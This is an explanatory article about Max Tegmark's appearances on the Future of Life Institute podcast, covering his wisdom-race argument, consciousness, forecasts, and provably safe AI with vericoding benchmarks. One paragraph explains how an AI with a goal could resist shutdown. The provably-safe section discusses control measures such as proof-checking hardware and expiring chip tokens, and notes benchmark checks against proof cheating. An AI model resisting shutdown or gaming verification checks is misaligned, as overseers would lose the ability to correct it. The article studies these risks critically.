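# Max Tegmark on the Future of Life Institute Podcast

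## The podcast, its hosts and the episodes with Tegmark

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-born physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. He has spoken on the institute's podcast since 2016, sometimes about a book he had written or the institute's projects, and sometimes with another guest. Most of his confirmed appearances were before 2022, and several are not mainly about AI.

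According to SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a speaker profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, Tegmark took degrees in economics and physics in Stockholm, left Sweden in 1990, finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and then held research posts in Munich and Princeton. He founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute*. The institute makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. Its best-known early product is the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research and governance. In a note beneath Tegmark (2015), *AI safety research on NPR*, FLI describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff. The note looks much newer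 than the article. By May 2026, Aguirre was FLI's chief executive.

Tegmark and the podcast's guests repeatedly use four terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Gilgallon (2021) defines it in nearly the same way in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match those its designers or users intend.

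FLI works on existential risks from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change as well as AI. The podcast has covered the same subjects, so Tegmark also discusses anthrax in his episodes.

### Three hosts

The Future of Life Institute podcast started in 2015. By 12 June 2026 it had 269 episodes, roughly 310 hours of audio, according to a directory entry. The median episode lasts an hour and five minutes. Three people have hosted most of it, and their order is more certain than when each took over.

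Ariel Conn was hosting the podcast by 29 August 2017 and was still the host on 28 February 2019. Her episodes included an interview with one author, a holiday programme with half a dozen voices, and a two-part oral history. FLI published some of them on its website as short question-and-answer articles. It also made round-ups in which staff discussed the past year. The busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes, probably about half of them from one series. The Future of Life Institute's *Latest Episodes* lists *Not Cool*, a 27-part series on climate change that ran from September to November 2019.

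Lucas Perry followed Conn as host. He had been on the team since at least the 2016 year in review, and listener reviews on FLI's podcast page thank him as host and praise his in-depth interviews. His time as host fell between February 2019, the date of Conn's last dated episode, and March 2025, by which time his successor had taken over. The guests in 2020 and early 2021 were a varied group. Toby Ord discussed existential risk and George Church discussed synthetic biology, while other episodes covered secular Buddhism and "non-dual awareness". A parallel series, the *AI Alignment Podcast*, ran to 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020.

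Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen, is the current host and director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About*. He was interviewing guests by 13 March 2025. The format has become more consistent under him. Episodes usually have one outside guest, cover one subject and last an hour or more, though occasionally one is borrowed from another show, *The Cognitive Revolution*. Most episodes are now about AI.

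FLI made staff round-up episodes for 2016 and 2017, at the end of 2019 and in January 2021, but none appears among the episodes from about autumn 2023 to June 2026. Those round-ups were the natural place for Tegmark, as the institute's president, to appear. Their disappearance may explain part of his absence from the recent podcast, but it can't explain all of it, since Docker has interviewed other FLI people at length, including Aguirre.

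### The appearances

The table lists every episode in which Tegmark is confirmed to have taken part. It also includes the 2024 deepfakes episode, which has his name in the title, though his part in it is unclear from the description. "Probably Perry" means the host was inferred from the period when the episode came out.

| Date | Episode | Host | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2016 | 2016 year in review | Not named | Staff round-up, eight speakers | Developments of 2016 and hopes for 2017 |
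| 29 August 2017 | *Life 3.0* | Ariel Conn | Author interview | Tegmark's book on the future of AI |
| 21 December 2018 | *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* | Ariel Conn | Six experts | Reasons for optimism about the future |
| 28 February 2019 | Matthew Meselson, two parts | Ariel Conn | Three-way conversation | DNA, biological weapons, verification |
| 31 December 2019 | Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark | Probably Perry | Conversation | Consciousness, morality, effective altruism, myth |
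| 8 January 2021 | FLI team on 2020 | Probably Perry | Staff round-up | Favourite projects, lessons, needs for 2021 |
| 18 October 2021 | $25 million grants programme | Probably Perry | Announcement with two colleagues | Grants for research on AI existential safety |
| 24 May 2024 | Christian Nunes on deepfakes | Unclear, perhaps Tegmark | Interview | Deepfakes, their victims and legislation |

Two more staff round-ups might belong there. Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI And Existential Hope In 2018*, from the end of 2017, credits only "the FLI team", which talked about the Asilomar Principles, a new grants competition and a workshop on value alignment in Long Beach. The show notes for Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), dated 28 December 2019, give a timetable of more than an hour and a half, from staff introductions to reasons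 for hope, but name no speakers. Tegmark may well speak in both, but anyone quoting him from either would first need to find his voice on the recording or his name in a transcript.

The two appearances after January 2021 are very different. The grants episode lasts 25 minutes, according to the Future of Life Institute (2021) episode listing, and is essentially an announcement. Tegmark appears as president alongside Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan of the grants team. According to the show notes, he explains why the institute is offering the money and recalls how a grant changed his own career early on, while Berman and Filan discuss the fellowships and future priorities. The money came from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the community around Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency. When Gilgallon announced the programme that July, its stated purpose was to reduce existential risk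 in general, but by October the podcast was presenting it as a programme for *AI* existential safety.

Tegmark's role in the 2024 episode is less clear. The guest is Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women, and the show notes in Future of Life Institute's *Christian Nunes on Deepfakes (with Max Tegmark)* (2024) describe only what Nunes discusses. Episode titles that spring usually took the form "guest on subject", with no second name, so the added "(with Max Tegmark)" suggests that he interviewed Nunes in place of the regular host. This is a guess from the title, which the recording could confirm or refute.

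The table may be incomplete because it rests partly on episode lists that have gaps. FLI's own dated archive, Future of Life Institute's *Our content*, runs from 28 December 2019 to 25 February 2021 and has Tegmark in two titles, the Harari conversation and the January 2021 round-up. An undated list of episodes in Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* covers roughly spring 2021 to early 2022, and he appears only in the grants episode. A long Future of Life Institute episode list covering about autumn 2023 to June 2026 includes his name once, for the Nunes episode. A separate, fully dated Future of Life Institute list confirms that he is absent from 13 March 2025 to 26 May 2026.

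Later in 2026 the coverage is thin. Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026) has links to four episodes released between 6 and 27 October, none of them with Max Tegmark. (The guest on 27 October is Meia Chita-Tegmark, his fellow founder, and a careless search on the surname will confuse the two.)

That leaves several periods unchecked: the weeks after 25 February 2021, early 2022 to about autumn 2023, mid-June to the end of September 2026, and the time since 27 October 2026. For the years before December 2019, there are only individual episodes and no continuous list. The gap in 2022 and 2023 includes March 2023, when FLI published its pause letter asking for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. If Tegmark defended that letter on the institute's podcast, the episode would most likely fall in this gap.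 He may also speak in episodes whose titles don't name him, as he does in the 2016 round-up, where he is one of eight speakers.

### Author, president, conversation partner

Tegmark has come to the microphone in three capacities, and they affect how much weight a quotation can bear.

In August 2017 Tegmark appeared as an author with a new book, *Life 3.0*. Conn introduced him as co-founder and president of FLI, but the questions were about the book, and he gave his own views on the contest between the growing power of technology and the wisdom to manage it. Similarly, in December 2018 he was one of six experts whom Conn asked about their hopes, and others in the group, such as the futurist Anders Sandberg, had no post at FLI. Statements from these two episodes are evidence of what Tegmark thought, but treating them as FLI policy would require further evidence, such as a matching text from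 the institute.

In the staff round-ups and the grants episode, the speakers come closer to speaking for the institute. The January 2021 round-up began with a question about everyone's favourite project of the past year. Tegmark answered first, about a minute in, talking about the Future of Life Award, according to the timestamps in the Future of Life Institute (2021) show notes. FLI had released an episode about the 2020 award, for the eradication of smallpox, four weeks earlier. Tegmark was reporting on the organisation's work, but participants in a round-up answer individually, and he and his colleagues don't necessarily share every priority that one of them mentions. In Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), for example, Emilia Javorsky calls for a return to multilateralism and Jared Brown for robust engagement with government.

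Tegmark serves as a conversation partner in the Meselson episodes. Matthew Meselson is a Harvard biologist who helped bring about the international ban on biological weapons. In Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), Conn welcomes Tegmark as "both a guest and something of a co-host". Tegmark says nothing for a long stretch while Meselson describes how he and Frank Stahl separated DNA by density in a centrifuge to find out how it copies itself. Conn has to bring Tegmark in, and Meselson asks, "Max, where are you?" The two scientists then discuss theory and experiment, and the use of "supernatural" explanations as an excuse for not investigating something. Tegmark briefly extends that last point to intelligence before Conn returns to Meselson's years at Harvard.

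Those sentences are evidence of how Tegmark thinks about AI, but he was replying on the spot to someone else's remark about the history of science, so they shouldn't be treated as a prepared argument. Part two, Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark*, has even less to do with AI. It is about three episodes in the history of chemical and biological warfare that Meselson knew well. In the Harari conversation, it also matters who raised a point and who merely went along with it.

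At the end of the 2017 interview, asked what ordinary people can do, Tegmark answers that "we set up a website" to collect ideas about the future, and he briefly sounds like the head of an organisation rather than an author. Conn worked for the institute, of which Tegmark was president, and was interviewing him about his own book, so a reader shouldn't expect cross-examination. She did raise objections, including that many AI researchers see no cause for worry and that the outcomes he feared might be improbable.

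### Which text of the 2017 interview to use

FLI published two written versions of the *Life 3.0* interview on the same day. The article on the podcast page, Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017), is easier to find but carries a warning that the interview "has been heavily edited for brevity". The full transcript is in Davey's *Transcript* (2017).

The transcript opens with Conn quoting Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's praise for the book, giving her name and welcoming Tegmark. The article puts the praise in an unsigned introduction, omits Conn, and then presents nine unsigned questions with short answers.

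There are also cuts within the answers. Tegmark explains that researchers disagree about what will happen if AI goes beyond the human level, and the next paragraph starts, "Then there are a lot of very serious AI researchers who think..." No other group is mentioned before this, so presumably Tegmark had described one and an editor took it out. A little later the interviewer asks what to do if "we actually create an AI or multiple AI systems that can do this", and it is no longer clear what "this" was.

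The article can still serve as a summary, and FLI was open about the editing. But it is a poor source for exact wording, the order of an argument, or any claim that Tegmark did not mention something in 2017. The full transcript is better for these purposes, with the recording as the final check.

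## The race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it

People have usually learned to live with a new technology by having accidents with it. They invented fire, made mistakes and invented the fire extinguisher. They invented the car, crashed it for years and added seatbelts and airbags. Tegmark gave Conn both examples in August 2017, in the full transcript by Davey, and then argued that this method stops working once a technology is powerful enough. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and eventually superhuman AI, he said, learning from mistakes is "a terrible strategy", because the first try might be the only one. People's wisdom in managing technology therefore has to keep ahead of its power. He calls this the wisdom race, and much of what he said about AI on the podcast up to January 2021 is some version of it. (The edited Future of Life Institute article leaves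 out the fire and the cars.)

The title of *Life 3.0* refers to how far that power might go. In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract from the book in Scientific American, Tegmark classifies life by how much of itself it can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0. Evolution produced both their bodies ("hardware") and their behaviour ("software"), so a bacterium swims towards sugar without having learned to. Humans are Life 2.0. Their bodies evolved, but they learn languages and skills, and a girl who discovers that she has a peanut allergy can change her behaviour immediately. He estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes of information, while their DNA stores only about one gigabyte. Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well. Nothing alive today can do that, though he says people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as 2.1.

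Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, objects to the computer analogy, which he traces to the cybernetics of the late 1940s. Today's computers separate hardware and software completely, but brains don't. Tegmark's own figures suggest this, since he locates a person's "software" in synaptic connections, which are part of the body. The classification still works as a rough scale, and the argument about safety doesn't depend on it. The economist Robin Hanson makes a more damaging complaint. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the book contains little about redesigned hardware and is really about a "singularity", in which AI takes off very quickly. The speed of that takeoff would greatly affect whether people got a second chance.

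### From human-level AI to a mistake nobody can undo

Tegmark starts from the premise that people will probably build human-level AI eventually. As a physicist, he regards intelligence as information processing by moving particles, with no "secret sauce" in the brain, and he knows of no physical law against machines that are more intelligent than people in every way. That makes such machines possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will succeed in building them. For his view that someone will, he relies on the opinion of his colleagues, most of whom, he said, were asking when rather than if. He told anyone who put the chance at 1% that people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The comparison justifies some precaution, but how much depends on what the precaution costs. In 2017 he was asking for research grants, which are cheap compared with giving up a technology.

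He then argued that a very capable machine might not share people's goals. People would have to get it to learn those goals, adopt them, and keep them as it became smarter. Parents struggle to get their children to do the first two. Children who once loved Lego also get bored with it, and Tegmark didn't want machines to lose interest in helping people in the same way. He said nobody had solved these problems, but he offered no proof that they are insoluble.

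A machine that obeys the wrong person is dangerous too. Tegmark said that giving a society technology too powerful for its wisdom is like handing out grenades in a daycare centre. Some people have always wanted to kill as many others as possible, but in the Stone Age they had only rocks and sticks. He expected lethal autonomous weapons to cut the cost of mass destruction from billions of dollars to thousands or hundreds. He proposed starting with "baby ethics", which means building simple values that almost everyone shares into today's machines. His example was an autopilot that refuses to fly into buildings or below the height of the mountains on its map, which he thought would have stopped the Germanwings pilot Andreas Lubitz. That might work for a known hazard if the pilot leaves the autopilot on, but this case is far simpler than a machine whose goals nobody has managed to specify.

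The argument depends mostly on the claim that the first serious mistake may be the last. People could learn from fire because a fire burns out, leaves survivors who can see what went wrong, and doesn't change its behaviour when someone builds an extinguisher. An AI system that nobody can switch off differs in nearly every respect. If it has a goal, a shutdown would usually stop it from reaching that goal, so it has a reason to prevent one. People might understand their mistake and still be unable to correct it.

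However, this applies only to systems that people can no longer control. AI systems also fail in ways that people notice and repair, and if abilities grow gradually, there may be years of such failures to learn from. If AI takes off suddenly, as in the scenario that Hanson finds at the centre of the book, there may be very few. Tegmark didn't argue for a sudden takeoff in the interview. He said only that the first time *might* be the only one, which is hard to dispute but doesn't indicate how many warnings to expect.

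In Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), Tegmark complains that people have done so little in response to the warnings from nuclear near misses. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw five incoming American missiles on his early warning system in September 1983 and, mostly on instinct, judged them a false alarm. Tegmark says there have been dozens of such near misses, yet the world still had some 14,000 hydrogen bombs and was relying on luck. So people have had several second chances even with nuclear weapons, one of his own examples of a technology that allows no mistakes.

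COVID-19 gave Tegmark a better-documented case. In the January 2021 Future of Life Institute round-up, he said the pandemic was modest compared with smallpox, but many governments had ignored repeated warnings and chosen almost the worst possible strategy, with enormous costs and a great deal of suffering. South Korea did far better, with about 500 deaths among more than 50 million people by his count, which he attributed to its memory of SARS. This is the old method of learning from accidents, and it worked because SARS was survivable and recent. Tegmark concluded that people shouldn't assume their governments will handle the next risk well, including any from AI.

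Tegmark told Conn that work on managing AI has to start early because answers needed in 30 years might take 30 years to find. He didn't want people to begin the night before "some guys on Red Bull" switched on something they didn't fully understand. He said almost all the funding at the time went into making AI more powerful.

### Choosing a destination

Tegmark thinks wisdom includes knowing what one wants. When students ask him for career advice, he expects them to describe a future they hope for, and a student who talked only about cancer and accidents would have a poor plan. He thinks humanity makes this mistake when it imagines the future through dystopian films. In *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), the book's advice is to ask what people want to happen instead of asking what will happen, as if the future were fixed.

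The book's twelve scenarios are an exercise in doing so, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. Two of them show that safety alone can't settle which future to aim for. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce extraordinary technology and wealth. They have solved the problem of control, but the result can still be terrible, depending on who the controllers are. In "1984", a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently stops progress towards superintelligence. People avoid the dangers of superintelligence but live in a society few of them would choose.

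Tegmark didn't choose among these scenarios. He told Conn that he was keeping "a very open mind" about the best path, and that humanity's most important decision would be whether to create superintelligence, in what form and with what goals. By October 2025, FLI had taken a firmer position. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* backs a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The "1984" scenario is awkward for that position, though a conditional ban needn't be permanent or require a police state.

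He also believes that a shared positive vision makes people cooperate. In December 2018 he said that Kennedy's space programme produced the investments that led to Silicon Valley, and that a positive vision helped unify Germany and Italy. These examples are weaker than he made them sound, because Kennedy was competing with the Soviet Union and both unifications involved wars.

Whose vision should count is a harder question. Tegmark asked Conn whether AI should serve the goals of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or ISIS, and said that "tech nerds" like himself shouldn't decide alone because everyone's future was at stake. He said the same about how to share the wealth if machines did all the work, and how people without jobs would find meaning. He was hopeful about finding meaning, since children seem happy enough without jobs. He proposed a conversation about these questions but no procedure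 for concluding it. The online survey accompanying the book had 14,866 responses at one count, but all came from people who chose to take part, so it can't represent everyone. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, another guest in the December 2018 episode, preferred not to choose a single set of values. She argued that many things people considered moral a century ago now look wrong, so it would be better to build a framework in which people and AIs with different values can cooperate voluntarily.

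### Laptops, missiles and lobsters

Conn asked in 2017 whether researchers should work on near-term risks or long-term ones. Tegmark wanted both, and thought the near-term work would help with the long-term risks. Making computers that don't crash or get hacked saves lives now and trains researchers for the harder project. He saw no hope of trusting a superintelligent machine if people couldn't build a laptop that reliably did what they wanted. The near-term work does help, but it probably won't be enough. A laptop is an easier case, because its maker knows what it is supposed to do and can fix it after a crash. In the December 2018 Future of Life Institute episode, Anders Sandberg said he thought ordinary software was unreliable mostly because customers wouldn't pay for quality, whereas powerful learning systems would need entirely new forms of engineering.

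Tegmark also tried to clear up a confusion by explaining that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, by which he means having subjective experience. Someone running from a heat-seeking missile cares only about its behaviour, not whether it feels anything. Consciousness does matter for how people should treat a machine. An owner could switch off an unfeeling helper robot without guilt, but the moral position would be very different if the robot felt things as people do. He thought consciousness also matters for the distant future, because if machines replaced humanity and nobody was there to experience anything, the universe might as well have died.

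A machine's apparent feelings can still affect safety, because people who believe it is conscious, rightly or wrongly, may hesitate to turn it off.

He went further into this when he interviewed the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Morality, Effective Altruism & Myth* (2019), which Lucas Perry introduces. Both men think that morality depends on subjective experience and that intelligence can exist without it. Harari compared intelligence without consciousness to aeroplanes, which fly faster than birds without having feathers. Tegmark thinks consciousness is a matter of information processing, so silicon should support it as well as carbon does. Harari shares the hunch but wouldn't call it knowledge, since every known case is organic and something in the biochemistry may be essential. People had told Tegmark for years that lobsters feel no pain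 in boiling water, and he feared they would make an equally convenient mistake about machines.

They disagreed more sharply about using arithmetic in ethics. Tegmark cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, which also prevents all the lives that might have followed. Harari doubted that experiences can be added up. He said that no number of people enjoying ice cream makes up for a murder, and he would not build a moral system on such sums. Tegmark granted that trading pleasures against harms was difficult, but he still calculated that if an accidental nuclear war has a 1% chance per year and would kill 7 billion people, the average toll is 70 million a year. Harari's doubt weakens the argument from future generations much more than the case for preventing a war that would kill most people now alive, and he agreed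 that the public worries too little about nuclear weapons.

Tegmark accepted Harari's view that large societies hold together through common stories and that the current ones are failing, but he was more impatient to replace them. He wanted to start listing ingredients for a new story, and he thought it should be global and include technology. Harari said he didn't know the new story, and that two people in conversation don't create one anyway. He was spending his time defending liberal democracy against nostalgic alternatives, although he expected AI and biotechnology to undermine its belief in free will. Tegmark offered the Swedish welfare state of 1945 as a precedent, an optimistic plan that many countries later copied, and asked what a "welfare 3.0" might look like. Harari suggested better mental health care and diets tailored to each person, which are worthwhile but much narrower than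 the global story Tegmark wanted.

### Which forecasts have dated

Harari also thought AGI was very unlikely within 30 years, and that talking about it distracted people from what "primitive AI" was certain to do to jobs and politics. Tegmark answered that most AI researchers in a recent survey had guessed decades.

In 2017 he had told Conn that the field was split. Some researchers thought superhuman AI would never arrive or was hundreds of years away, and considered concern about it silly, while many others expected it within decades. At the Asilomar meeting the median guess was "some decades", though people who attend such a meeting may take the subject more seriously than most. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports longer estimates from a broader group. Of the fellows of the main American AI association who took part, 67% expected superintelligence eventually, but more than 25 years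 away. The results conflict less than they seem to, because superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI.

The view that AGI is "hundreds of years" away has held up worst. As of December 2026, AI systems do long, skilled tasks in software and mathematics with little help, and nobody can sensibly put off thinking about AGI because it is centuries away. Tegmark's remark that very few scientists talked seriously about machines outsmarting people at every task is also out of date. The fellows' forecast, which will be wrong if superintelligence arrives before 2041, looks much less likely to hold than it did. The other dispute he described, about whether things will go well once AI passes the human level, remains open.

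### Is technology neutral?

Tegmark said in December 2018 that technology is morally neutral, giving the example of fire, which can warm a home or burn down the neighbour's house. He said people had concentrated on making technology powerful, because that makes money and "it's cool", and had neglected how to steer it and where to go with it. He described FLI's core goal as bringing attention back to those two questions. A year later he told Harari that AI was "no different than fire" in this respect. Harari largely agreed, pointing out that the Soviet Union and the United States had built very different societies with the same technologies.

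Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark's fellow founder, was less sure. He also called technology an extension of human will, but he thought some technologies "take on a bit of a life of their own". Landmines lend themselves to harm in a way that vaccines don't, whatever their inventors intended. Addictive drugs, gambling, sugary food and certain online platforms give people what they want at the time but leave them regretting it, and industries grow up around the demand. Conn had merged several days of interviews into one episode, so Aguirre may not have been replying to Tegmark directly, but his objection is a good one. Gaia Dempsey, a technology entrepreneur in the same episode, added that tools shape how their users think. If so, the technology people are trying to steer also influences how they steer it.

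Discussing his lessons from 2020 in the January 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, Tegmark said that the robots had come to hack people rather than kill them. Companies had used machine-learning algorithms to keep users watching advertisements, and the algorithms had learned to show material that made people angry, whether or not it was true, because it worked best. He believed that the resulting filter bubbles had already done a lot of harm to democracy. He didn't think the companies were evil, only that they were trying to make a profit and society had failed to set rules for them.

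He also recommended *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper by Mohamed Abdalla and his brother that compares how big technology companies and big tobacco companies have used money to silence academic critics. It supports his concern about the companies' influence, but it isn't evidence that recommendation algorithms polarise voters, and for that he cited nothing in the episode. (What he wanted done about the companies belongs with his later proposals for regulation.)

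If he is right about the algorithms, though, the comparison with fire fails. People decide whether to use fire to heat a house or burn one down, but on his account nobody intended the algorithms to damage democracy. A superintelligence would fit the comparison even less well, since he had warned Conn about machines with goals of their own, and fire has none. He can give up the claim that technology is neutral and still keep his argument about the wisdom race. That argument requires only that people can still change a technology's course, which is more urgent when the technology tends towards harm.

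David Nicholson, who ran the Future of Life Award, challenged even that. He said in the same round-up, without mentioning Tegmark, that people wrongly think of technology as a neutral, passive force that will submit to their whims. He didn't believe anyone had adequate control over nuclear weapons, and he thought arguments for disarmament that cite costs and risks rely on the same technical way of thinking that keeps the weapons in place. His other example was social media. People who can't stop scrolling are usually told to delete an app, install one that monitors their use or turn off notifications, but none of these steps makes them ask how the technology came to shape their lives.

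Nicholson is persuasive about how little control people have now, but he doesn't show that they can't gain more. His favourite project of the year was the award for the eradication of smallpox, a Cold War effort in which the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated to end the disease with a vaccine. He gave much of the credit to that cooperation and to the trust of people in developing countries, without which, he said, the disease would have been far harder to contain.

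## Understanding AI systems and proving them safe

Provably safe AI is the proposal to run powerful AI only where a machine-checked proof shows that it meets safety requirements. Tegmark is one of its main advocates, but the podcast's fullest known treatment of it is the 6 October 2023 interview with Steve Omohundro, who had written a paper on the subject with Tegmark a month earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) lists nearly two hours of topics, including tamper-proof hardware, the risks of totalitarianism and whether anyone can formalise safety. The episode explains the proposal, but Tegmark's own wording is in the paper and in two short talks that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published in 2023 and 2025.

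The proposal draws on two fields. Mechanistic interpretability means working out how a neural network produces its outputs from its internals. Researchers can read every number inside a network, but they have to work out what the numbers do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, an exact written statement of what it must do. Testing can't give the same assurance, because a proof covers every possible input and testers can try only a tiny share of them. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

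### From a trained network to code with a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) assumes a hostile and very capable opponent. AI companies train their models on people's preferences, which makes bad behaviour rarer but does not eliminate it, and a clever enough machine or user may find the bad behaviour that remains. Tegmark made the same point in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), saying that guardrails only try to prevent harm, but the harm has to be impossible when the adversary is superintelligent.

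In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, neural networks do the learning. They learn well because engineers can calculate which small change to each internal number would improve the results. Engineers can't do this with ordinary programs, where changing one character usually breaks the program. But the two think this advantage ends with training, and that ordinary software could then do the same calculation as the trained network about as efficiently.

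AI then extracts what the network has learned and turns it into ordinary code. The network might do this itself, much as a physicist can write down how a ball falls even though nobody can read the rule from the physicist's brain. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI could explain itself that well, and by then it might be too late. They propose instead that a second AI analyze the first network, which would automate mechanistic interpretability.

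People write the specification, with help from AI, and AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call the result proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s.

Finally, hardware checks the proof and won't run anything that lacks one. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. One of their examples is a plane that won't fly into buildings, a safeguard Tegmark had described to Conn in 2017. Chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire, so that whoever issues them could shut down every AI system that depends on them. Tegmark and Omohundro first heard of the token supply from Anthony Aguirre. This part of the plan works only if every maker of powerful chips takes part, and it gives a lot of power to whoever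 sets the rules.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, the property can be violated, and a powerful AGI may find out how. The logic is sound, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. A safe system might have a proof too long for anyone to discover. They answer that without a proof, people would rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't rule out every other path.

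### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A proof is a string of symbols. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) strings of length 100, too many for any computer to search. But checking a given proof is quick, because the checker only has to read it through and confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, has a checker of just 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

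The search becomes much easier if the problem can be divided. Two proofs of 50 symbols each have about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ candidates between them, which is still a lot but a tiny fraction of 10³⁰. Good mathematicians use intuition to find the intermediate steps that divide a problem, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to learn to do the same.

People therefore only have to understand the specification and trust the checker, which the AI must not be allowed to write. They don't have to trust the AI that found a proof, or even understand the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

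The figure of 300 lines is a little optimistic, however, because it applies to Metamath, while AI systems mostly write verified programs in other languages. One of these, Dafny, relies heavily on an automatic solver that is itself a large program, and a bug in the solver could cause it to accept a false proof.

### Vericoding

Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. He contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which someone asks for a program in plain English and may get one with bugs. In the 2025 talk, he said AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When people supplied only the specification, he said, AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

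The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and eleven colleagues, including Tegmark. They collected 12,504 formal specifications, of which 7,141 were in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The tasks came from coding exercises, the documentation of mathematical software and earlier benchmarks, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. The team discarded tasks that failed to compile or fell short on quality, leaving 10,868. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still describes the collection as the largest of its kind.

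Each task consists of a specification with gaps where the program and proof should go. One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. A model fills the gaps, and a script checks for known ways of cheating, such as a command telling the checker to assume the result. The checker then runs, and if it rejects the answer, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

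| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Tegmark's percentages are from the right-hand column, so they are higher than any single model's score. The rise from 68% to 96% is also inflated, because it compares Claude 3 Opus working alone in June 2024 with the combined successes of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% by itself on the same 782 programs, which is still rapid progress.

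Results differed between the languages partly because Dafny and Verus prove many routine steps automatically, whereas Lean needs more guidance. Verus proofs also have to account for details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. The models had probably seen far more mathematics than software written in Lean. Tasks in all three languages were typically solvable in under 100 lines, and longer solutions were more likely to fail, so the benchmark didn't show that AI could verify a whole operating system.

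Later, in 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results and of properties of software that people use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Nobody will read proofs of the length reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), so a checker that is easy to trust is valuable here.

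Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that fully automatic verification didn't exist but might soon, and they have been largely right. In late 2025, Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were also working to formally verify the messaging app Signal, which he expected to be the first app of its kind to be verified. These projects start from software that people wrote and already understand fairly well, so they don't test whether anyone can turn a neural network into such software.

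### A sorting program that doesn't sort

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists but specifies only that no item in the output may be larger than the one after it. For [3, 1, 2], the intended output is [1, 2, 3]. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. An AI could prove this in a line or two, and the checker would be right to accept the proof, since the mistake is in the specification.

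The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Then [1, 2, 3] is the only acceptable answer. Without the requirement on counts, a program could turn [3, 1, 1] into [1, 3] and pass.

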